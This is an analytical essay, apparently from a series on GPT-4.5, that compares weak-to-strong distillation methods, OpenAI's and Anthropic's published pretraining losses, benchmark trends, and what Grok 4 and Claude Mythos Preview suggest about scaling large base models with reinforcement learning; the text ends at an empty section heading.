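Plain on-policy distillation can make a student worse when it is stronger than its teacher, because the loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, weaknesses included. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 after heavy reinforcement learning. Plain distillation from this teacher lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 56.7% to about 50%.

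Their solution was to teach the student only what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher. They kept two versions of the small model, from before and after that training, and rewarded each of the student's tokens by

ln p(teacher after) − ln p(teacher before)

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for a good token from 10% to 40%, and the large student already gives it 50%. Under plain distillation the reward is ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22, so the student becomes less likely to write the good token. Under the new rule the reward is ln(0.4/0.1) = +1.39, so the student becomes more likely to write it.

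This works because reinforcement learning leaves a trace of its reward in the model. If training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with strength β, the best possible result satisfies

ln p(after) − ln p(before) = reward/β − constant

where the constant is the same for every answer to a given task. The two versions of the small model therefore store an approximate copy of the reward, which the large student can learn from without a program that checks its answers.

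*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same idea. It adds the difference between the two small models' raw scores to the raw scores of the student's original base, and trains the student to match the result. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on the large student. It uses the small model only to strengthen the part of each update that points in the direction the small model had moved, or directly opposite to it. The table gives mathematics scores for all three methods.

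| | Sizes (parameters) | Teacher | Student before | After plain distillation | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 1.5 billion to 7 billion | 51.3% | 56.7% | about 50% | 63.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 billion to 8 billion | 48.8% | 17.0% | 46.5% | 51.8% |
| Park and colleagues | 4 billion to 8 billion | 38.7% | 26.0% | 39.4% | 51.9% |

The rows use different tests, so their scores are not comparable. Park and colleagues also averaged their trained models' scores over several points in training. But in every case, plain distillation left the student within about 2.5 points of its teacher, whether the student had started above or below it. With all three new methods, the student outscored its teacher.

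Students don't always surpass their teachers. In Yu and colleagues' coding tests, the student scored 60.9%, just below the teacher's 61.5%. But a student can far surpass a mediocre teacher. Park and colleagues used a half-trained teacher that solved 29% of a set of logic puzzles, and their student solved about 88%.

### What the transfer costs

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 Nvidia A100 chips for the small model and 320 hours for the larger one. The transfer took another 4 hours on 8 chips.

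| Route | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the 7-billion model | 10,240 |
| Reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion model | 5,120 |
| Transfer to the 7-billion model | 32 |

Training the small model first and then transferring its gains halved the cost and gave better results for the same number of reinforcement learning steps. A developer that had already trained the small model, as OpenAI had with o1 before it released GPT-4.5, would pay only for the transfer, which costs about 0.3% as much as training the larger model directly.

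Park and colleagues' method saves less because the large student still has to do its own reinforcement learning. The student reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than it would have needed with reinforcement learning alone. In return, the student's final performance does not depend only on what the small model learned.

Feng and colleagues' method takes the least compute but is also the least dependable. When Park and colleagues tried it on three tests, it averaged 37.8%, below plain distillation (45.7%) and reinforcement learning (45.4%). They used the settings from the original paper, and both groups warn that these methods are sensitive to their settings. Feng and colleagues found that the best rollout length and the best penalty for drifting from the starting point change with each pair of models. A developer would therefore have to tune the transfer on the large model,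 though at 32 chip-hours a trial it could run many more trials than with direct reinforcement learning.

The largest student in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, so they say little about what happens at the scale of GPT-4.5.

### Where the teacher's grades stop helping

A high-scoring teacher can also fail to improve its student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave a student with 1.5 billion parameters two different teachers. One had 7 billion parameters and slightly higher mathematics scores, but it came from the same training process as the student, and the student did not improve. The other had only 1.5 billion parameters but had been trained with reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. This is encouraging for developers with a new large base model, because the skills that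 transferred best were the ones reinforcement learning had added.

Distillation can also erase such skills. When Li and colleagues trained a model to match its own version from before reinforcement learning, it lost everything that reinforcement learning had added. Distilling from the 7-billion-parameter teacher caused the same loss, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

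The teacher's grades become less reliable as the text gets longer, because the student's writing drifts away from anything the teacher would have written. When Li and colleagues had the teacher take over the student's answers after 1,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 37 percentage points, but when it took over after 16,000, accuracy rose by only 2. Feng and colleagues similarly got better results from rollouts of 2,000 tokens than from 6,000. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) points out that on agent tasks, the teacher also grades each token without seeing how the episode ends. Long agent rollouts take the most compute to generate on a very large model, so this method is least reliable where it would save the most compute.

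### How developers use it

Most large developers that have described on-policy distillation use it to merge skills, not to avoid reinforcement learning at full size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train specialist models in one area each, then trained the final model by on-policy distillation from them. This distillation "entirely replaced" the single reinforcement learning run in which DeepSeek had previously mixed all the areas.

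Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that several other developers do the same, because skills gained in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade during the next. The teachers usually have the same base model and size as the student. For instance, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each, which had to take turns on the chips because they did not all fit in memory at once. A developer that works this way still has to run reinforcement learning on large models.

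### What it could have done for GPT-4.5

OpenAI had a suitable teacher before it released GPT-4.5, since o1 solved twice as many AIME problems as GPT-4.5 did. The experiments above suggest that even plain distillation could have brought GPT-4.5 most of the way to o1's level in mathematics. o1 would have been a poor teacher for factual questions, where GPT-4.5 was well ahead and copying o1 might have made it less accurate.

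Teaching a very large student this way appears to take relatively little compute. If a student with a trillion active parameters needed as many tokens as Thinking Machines' student with 8 billion, its share of the work would take about 10^22 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the compute estimated earlier for a ten-million-rollout reinforcement learning run. However, the larger student might need more tokens, and it would still have to generate rollouts on machines poorly suited to it.

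The basic method was not new either, since Thinking Machines traces it to papers from 2023. OpenAI used data from smaller models in GPT-4.5's post-training, but described this only as a way to improve alignment. Employees cited in DeepLearning.AI's summary *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* said that synthetic data in Orion's pretraining had left the model too similar to its predecessors. This may have made OpenAI cautious. Although that happened in pretraining, Feng and colleagues found the same problem when their student copied a weaker teacher. The techniques for avoiding it in distillation, at least those in the three papers compared here, date from the summer and autumn of 2026.

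### Nesov's conjecture about GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 came out soon after GPT-5.4, although its base was new. Nesov has suggested that OpenAI could have post-trained it quickly by distilling from versions of GPT-5.4 that already had extensive reinforcement learning. This is a conjecture based partly on what DeepSeek did with V4, and Nesov cites no evidence from OpenAI. DeepSeek's example is limited support because, as Nesov notes, DeepSeek did not disclose in its report what kind of models the teachers were. Nesov also expects that distilling from GPT-5.4 would give a worse result than running reinforcement learning on GPT-5.5's own base or distilling from specialists built on that base.

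Nesov also suggests that OpenAI may have pretrained the new base during 2025 on ordinary eight-chip servers. It would then have had six months or more with enough rack-scale machines to develop the model's reinforcement learning without needing to distill from GPT-5.4.

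## What base-model loss shows about GPT-4.5 and its successors

If OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a new base and post-trained it quickly, as Nesov suggests, part of its advantage over GPT-4.5 came from the base. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, which makes that part easier to estimate. These losses are the best public evidence on whether GPT-4.5's base was sound, because post-training doesn't affect them.

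### A three-token example

OpenAI measures loss on code. Suppose a model has read "for i in" and must predict the next three tokens, "range", "(" and "n".

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| range | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| ( | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| n | 0.12 | 2.12 |

The three logarithms add up to 2.68, so the average, or log-perplexity, is 0.89. The perplexity is the exponential of that, about 2.4, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.4 equally likely tokens. Most of the loss comes from the third token, where the programmer could have used almost any name.

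If a better model raised the probability of "n" from 0.12 to 0.13 and changed nothing else, the average loss would fall by 0.027 to 0.867, about as large an improvement as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Over a typical file of 1,000 tokens, a difference of 0.028 per token makes the probability of the whole file e^28 times as high under the better model, a factor of more than a trillion.

The perplexity calculation scores the model's immediate prediction. Letting the model reason first does not lower the score, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's article.

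### The published losses

The test text comes from OpenAI's codebase, and the company kept it out of training. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026), a Japanese newspaper report, lists every value on OpenAI's chart, which covers thirteen released models and one internal model. The table shows these values beside the Epoch Capabilities Index scores that Epoch AI had recorded by 1 September 2026.

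| Date | Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 126.2 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 126.0 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o / o1 | 0.904 | 128.8 / 142.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.6 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.902 | 137.5 / 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 / GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | 150.0 / 149.6 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 153.3 |
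| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex / GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 156.2 / 156.5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 158.7 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 161.1 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | – |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 | – |

Models to which OpenAI gives the same value presumably share a base model. The chart therefore suggests that the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 used GPT-4.1's base model, although press reports had said that the version it previewed in December 2024 was based on GPT-4o.

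According to Zvi, the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and similar scores for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, released fourteen months apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

The exact values support the first comparison better than the second. GPT-5.5's loss is 0.028 below GPT-4.5's, a gain three quarters as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-5.4 comes closest to GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.871. Still, OpenAI released three bases after GPT-4.5 with higher losses and did not match it for a year. A badly damaged pretraining run would be unlikely to have produced the company's best base model of 2025.

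### Was the loss on trend for the compute?

GPT-4.5's base could be the best of its time and still fall short of what ten times the compute should have bought. OpenAI has not published the loss it predicted, but the chart allows a rough estimate. By OpenAI's naming convention, the steps from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 are both tenfold increases in compute. If each step leaves the same fraction of the loss above a fixed floor, then

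predicted loss = floor + (0.913 − floor)² / (0.986 − floor)

GPT-4.5 should have reached a loss of 0.845 if the floor is zero, or 0.859 if the floor is 0.7. It reached 0.876, so it made about half to two thirds of the predicted improvement. This would fit the remark by OpenAI engineers that data had become a tighter limit than compute.

But the estimate could be off if the chart doesn't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, a concern Zvi reports. If a tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token carries more information, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the code equally well. If GPT-4.5 used the newer tokenizer and it produced 3% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4.5's loss on the older scale would be 0.876 × 0.97 = 0.850, within the predicted range.

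A tokenizer correction of 2% or 3% is therefore enough to make a disappointing pretraining run look normal. It would also make the losses in the years after GPT-4 look less flat. It would not change the comparison of GPT-4.5 with its successors unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

### METR's reading of the acceleration

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the thirteen released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

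At the earlier rate, GPT-4.5's lead of 0.026 to 0.028 over GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was worth 14 or 15 months of progress.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) objects that METR left out the most obvious explanation for the acceleration, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in a few quick steps. gw cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said around March 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, that a model code-named Spud brought together two years of research. gw claims only that other explanations have to beat this one, not that it is certainly right.

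Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part of it to automation, 日本時事新聞 reports. GPT-4.5 does not fit easily with the idea of two failed years, because its loss was well below that of neighbouring models on the chart. OpenAI had a larger, better base model in early 2025 and went back to weaker ones, which makes more sense if the difficulty was post-training the large model or paying to run it.

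METR also warns against comparing OpenAI's losses directly with those Anthropic published on 4 December, because the companies measured them on different data. Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the acceleration is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

### Why benchmark scores did not accelerate

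OpenAI's base-model losses show a break in early 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index does. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, loss fell by 0.060 and the Epoch index rose by 7.8 points. GPT-4.5's loss was only 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, yet GPT-4.5 scored 8.3 points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A given improvement in loss therefore brought more than twice as many points in the earlier case, even if the better base model accounts for all of the later gain.

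In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores when loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI's models have differed in how much of their strength came from lower loss and how much from better use of tokens, so loss and index scores need not move together. METR published this as a hypothesis in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

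OpenAI's record before 2026 fits the hypothesis, because its scores rose fastest when its base-model losses were changing least. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index's well-known acceleration in 2024 at first came only from OpenAI's models, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reasoning training caused this too.

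The evidence that reasoning training helps everywhere is weaker. In an April 2026 report on whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such constrained settings.

The indices may also fail to measure some of the gains from a lower loss. Pachocki says breakthroughs in an internal test on unsolved mathematics problems began once OpenAI used a model with a loss of about 0.76. An index cannot measure such results if its component tests are too easy.

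### Code and the size of the test set

Toby Ord objects to the choice of test text. Newer models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. Raschka mentions choosing how much code to include in the training mix as one of the unglamorous ways developers still improve pretraining. More code in the mix would make the gains of 2026 look larger than they were.

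If this objection is right and GPT-5.5 owes some of its 0.028 lead to more code, the two base models are closer in other areas than the chart suggests. GPT-4.5 might even be ahead in some of them, since it was unusually good at factual recall.

Vladimir Ivanov tested a version of the objection on models with public weights. Ivanov measured their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using three datasets for each and only material from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the main result changed little whichever set Ivanov used. This supports using code as a test text, but it does not show how OpenAI's own training mix changed.

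Another weakness is that OpenAI's test set is small, as the company acknowledges. The models are all tested on the same text, so a hard passage raises all their losses together, and the differences between models are more reliable than the losses themselves. But these differences still contain some chance error. Suppose the losses of two models on a single token typically differ by 0.5 in either direction. Over 10,000 independent tokens, the error in the average difference would be about 0.5 / √10,000 = 0.005. That is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.4, but less than a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the real error for a given number of tokens would be larger.

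### GPT-4.5 against GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, scores 158.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 21 points above GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's 90% range is 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5 and 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5, so the gap is far larger than the uncertainty. The table compares pairs of OpenAI models, most of which have base models with similar loss.

| Comparison | Change in loss | Change in index score |
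|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | none | +13.9 |
| GPT-4.1 to o3 | none | +9.5 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) to GPT-4.1 | −0.002 | +8.2 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.2 | +0.012 | +15.7 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +18.9 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 | −0.028 | +21.0 |

The comparison with GPT-5.4 is the most informative. Its base model was about as good as GPT-4.5's by this measure, and it scored almost 19 points higher a year later. GPT-5.2 scored almost 16 points higher than GPT-4.5 with a worse base model.

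The better base explains a modest part of GPT-5.5's 21-point lead. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 also lowered the loss by 0.028, and it added 8.3 points. If each unit of loss reduction added as many points as it did from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same reduction would add at most 3.6 points. That leaves 13 to 17 points, or roughly 60% to 80% of the lead, for post-training and thinking time.

These two sources are hard to separate. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, computing power spent on answers and the use of reasoning tokens all grew in the same few months. GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version from May 2026, scores 143.6, 15 points below GPT-5.5 and only 6 above GPT-4.5. If Instant shares GPT-5.5's base, most of GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-4.5 depends on skills that a model shows only when it thinks at length. OpenAI has not confirmed that they share a base, and Instant would also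 score lower if it were a smaller model. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power per answer, scores 3 points above the standard version, so the extra computation still helps, but less.

GPT-4.1 has nearly the same index score as GPT-4.5, although its loss is 0.026 higher. This and GPT-4.1's lead in coding suggest that it had better ordinary post-training or better data. But if OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to teach GPT-4.1, some of GPT-4.1's score is due to the larger model, and comparing the two scores understates GPT-4.5's advantage.

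Epoch AI draws separate trend lines through the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. On GPT-4.5's release date, the non-reasoning line stands at 135.6 and the reasoning line at 143.8. GPT-4.5 scored two points above the non-reasoning line and six below the reasoning line. It holds the record among non-reasoning models, but its lead over their trend line is well within the uncertainty, and GPT-4.5 itself helped to set that line.

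If reasoning training had added as much to GPT-4.5 as it did to GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, the resulting model would have scored between 147 and 152. The best model on the index in February 2025 was o1 at 142.7, and GPT-5 reached 150.0 only in August. By this estimate, a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have led the index at launch by at least four points, and its release would probably have looked like a success. Like the earlier estimates for single benchmarks, this one assumes that a larger base model gains as much from reasoning training as a smaller one.

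### Open models with equal losses

Ivanov's study measures how fast models improve when the quality of the base stays the same. It covers 19 open reasoning models with between 8 billion and one trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov fitted

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

after adjusting the losses so that they do not depend on each model's tokenizer. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. The number c is the yearly gain at a fixed loss, which came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, and dividing one number by the other gives 52%.

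So about half of the progress in open models came from something other than lower pretraining loss. Ivanov concludes that if governments or companies capped loss to slow AI down, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. For GPT-4.5, the result implies that later post-training would have kept improving the model even if OpenAI had left its base model unchanged.

The release date in Ivanov's formula stands in for everything that improved over time, including reinforcement learning, fine-tuning data and the ability to use long chains of thought. Ivanov studied only reasoning models, so the release date does not capture the jump from a chat model to a reasoning model. A comparison that starts from GPT-4.5 has to add that jump.

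| Part of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training as OpenAI practised it by early 2025 | 9.5 (GPT-4.1 to o3) | 13.9 (GPT-4o to o1) |
| Later progress at equal loss, at Ivanov's rate | 6.9 (since o3) | 9.3 (since o1) |
| Lower pretraining loss | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Total | 20.0 | 31.5 |

The actual gap is 21 points, so only the low estimates fit. One likely reason is that a better base model helps less than the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 suggests. Another is that GPT-4.5's large base model would have gained less from o1's training than GPT-4o did. On the low estimates, OpenAI could have closed nearly half the gap with methods it already had in early 2025, and another third came from methods that nobody had developed yet.

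Ivanov's rate may not carry over to closed models such as OpenAI's, especially if a cap on loss pushed developers to put all their effort into post-training and thinking time. The sample leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models, because it did not fit on Ivanov's machine. Restricting the sample, for example to models from one developer, could shift the estimate more, although it stayed within the margin of error. Open models can also improve by learning from the answers of stronger closed models, but frontier developers have no stronger model to learn from.

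OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 a year later, the index rose by 10.6 points while base-model loss fell by 0.016. At the same two rates as before, that drop in loss accounts for 2 to 5 points of the gain, leaving 6 to 9 for everything else. Ivanov's 6.9 is within that range, but the check covers only one company over one year, when its base models were barely improving.

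## Large models that did receive heavy reinforcement learning

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well GPT-4.5 would have done with reasoning training. xAI later applied heavy reinforcement learning to a large base model with Grok 4 in July 2025, and Anthropic probably did the same with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. If weak post-training held back the large models of 2024 and 2025, these two should have clearly beaten the smaller models of their time.

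### Grok 4's training budget

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the launch announcement, describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. xAI said that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient, and that it had extended its checkable tasks from mathematics and coding to many more subjects. It reported smooth gains over more than ten times as much compute as before.

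xAI said it had spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) adds that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining, which it calls a first in the industry. xAI's launch slides showed about the same amount of pretraining for both models. If that pretraining took one unit of compute, Grok 3 used about 1.1 units in total and Grok 4 about 2, an increase of roughly 80% rather than tenfold. Elon Musk claimed a much larger increase at the launch, where R&D World quotes him as saying that Grok 4 had 100 times more training than Grok 2, after one tenfold step to Grok 3 and another to Grok 4.

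Outsiders disagree about Grok 4's total training compute. Epoch AI put the cost of training at about $500 million. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, which it considers dubious, and other estimates closer to 10^26. The speed of the cluster favours the lower figure. At 30% of capacity, 200,000 chips of the H100's speed perform about 5 × 10^24 operations a day. If half of a 10^27 FLOP run went to reinforcement learning, that half would take them about 97 days, out of the roughly 140 between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4. But generating rollouts rarely comes near 30% of capacity, and at 3% the same work would take more than two and a half years. Half of a 10^26 FLOP run would take 97 days at 3%, which is just about possible.

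Grok 4's price also suggests that it was smaller than GPT-4.5. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a tenth of GPT-4.5's output price. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports 1.7 trillion total parameters, though it also lists the architecture details as undisclosed. Nesov guessed that GPT-4.5 had nearly 7 trillion. If both figures are roughly right, Grok 4 is better evidence about large training budgets than about very large models.

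### Grok 4 against smaller rivals

Grok 4 led on several difficult tests at launch. According to TBPN Digest, it scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, against 26.9% for the second-place model. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, xAI reported 15.9%, against about 8.6% for Claude Opus 4. In Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated business, Grok 4 ended with an average net worth of $4,694 and Opus 4 with $2,077. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel, scored 61.9% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

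Some of these results are less impressive than they look. Grok 4 scored 100% on the 2025 AIME, and TBPN Digest took this as a sign that the problems had leaked into the training data. Grok 4 Heavy's scores also depend on extra computation for each answer, which a developer can add to a model of any size.

Transformer reported later in 2025 that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but that observers did not judge it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", and that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

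Lohn's remark can apply to either stage of training, and xAI has not published a pretraining loss that would show which was weaker. Grok 4 is still some evidence against the claim that large models mainly lacked a reinforcement learning budget. xAI spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and the model led the field only briefly, without the large lead that the estimates for a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would suggest. xAI may even have spent too much on reinforcement learning, since its best share in the chess experiments was at most 28% of the combined budget. Grok 4 is weaker evidence against the claim that large models lacked a good recipe, because xAI could have spent heavily on tasks and methods that were worse than OpenAI's.

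### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, calls it the company's most capable model. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Anthropic offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. The card describes training on web data, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", but gives no parameter count or compute figure.

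Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. The last column of the table gives the share of Opus 4.6's failures that Mythos Preview eliminated.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 97.6% | 42.3% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 93.9% | 80.8% | 68% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder bugs) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 52% |
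| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82.0% | 65.4% | 48% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 37% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8% | 40.0% | 28% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 79.6% | 72.7% | 25% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 86.9% | 83.7% | 20% |

Two of the three judges of the mathematical proofs were Anthropic models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. Anthropic removed coding problems that its models might have memorised, and the lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

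Mythos Preview improved most on proofs and code, where a program or a strict grader can check the work, and less on tests that rely more on knowledge. This is what one would expect of a better base model with a lot of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Compared with GPT-4o, it had 39% fewer failures on factual questions and about 30% fewer on competition mathematics.

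In Anthropic's BrowseComp results, Mythos Preview used 226,000 tokens per task, while Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million for its best score. A developer could therefore charge 4.9 times as much per token for Mythos Preview without raising the customer's cost per task. This supports tmychow's argument that bigger models reach an answer with fewer tokens, at least on this test.

Slower generation puts large models at a disadvantage on some benchmarks. Terminal-Bench stops each task after a fixed time, so a slower model completes fewer steps. With corrected tasks and a four-hour limit, scores rose from 82% to 92.1% for Mythos Preview and from 68.3% to 75.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

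Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that includes internal benchmarks. Scores for its earlier models had risen about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, or five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored only 1.0 point above it. The error bars for Mythos Preview are wide because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it. METR had the same problem and could say only that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR had estimated about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5.

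Anthropic attributes the jump to specific advances by human researchers but considers the details too sensitive to publish. It was addressing whether AI had sped up its research, so a larger model or more training compute could also have contributed. It also did not say which stage of training improved. Mythos Preview fits the prediction that a large base model with substantial post-training should do well, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic has not said how large the base model was.

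### Kaplan's statement on training compute

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, both said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many had taken considerably less. This complicates the case for large models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes post-training.

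According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so fast that they account for most of the growth in capabilities. He considers the total compute of a training run a much weaker guide to a model now than its pretraining loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, although it would still need enormous compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

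Anthropic has an interest in this argument. California and New York laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models, and the company has lobbied since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. But the statement is a factual claim about its own training runs, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to understate them to regulators it is asking for stricter rules.

The same arithmetic as before shows how large such a model could be. If N is the number of active parameters and k the number of pretraining tokens per active parameter, pretraining takes

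6 × k × N² FLOP.

A budget of 10^26 FLOP allows about 370 billion active parameters at 120 training tokens per active parameter (k = 120), or about 530 billion at k = 60, if none of it goes to post-training. Nesov guessed that GPT-4.5 had about 830 billion. On these assumptions, Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models considerably smaller than GPT-4.5.

### Sizes inferred from prices

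Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" allows exceptions. The Mythos models and their close relatives, which Anthropic sells under the name Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. That would put Opus 4.5 to 4.8 among the models below 10^26 FLOP.

Nesov also had to revise a price-based estimate of the Opus 4 models' size because of the statement. The method subtracts a plausible profit margin from the price per token to get the cost, then estimates how large a model the chips could run for that money. If serving uses a smaller share of the chips' capacity than assumed, each operation costs more, and the same price implies a smaller model.

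| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chip capacity used in serving | 0.6 to 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Pretraining tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Pretraining compute by the formula above | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The price stayed the same, but the estimate of training compute fell by a factor of four. Inferring from price that Grok 4 was small or GPT-4.5 enormous involves the same uncertainty. The inference that GPT-4.5 was larger than Grok 4 is somewhat safer than an estimate of either model's size, because a tenfold difference in price is hard to explain by chip use alone.

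### What remains of the case for very large bases

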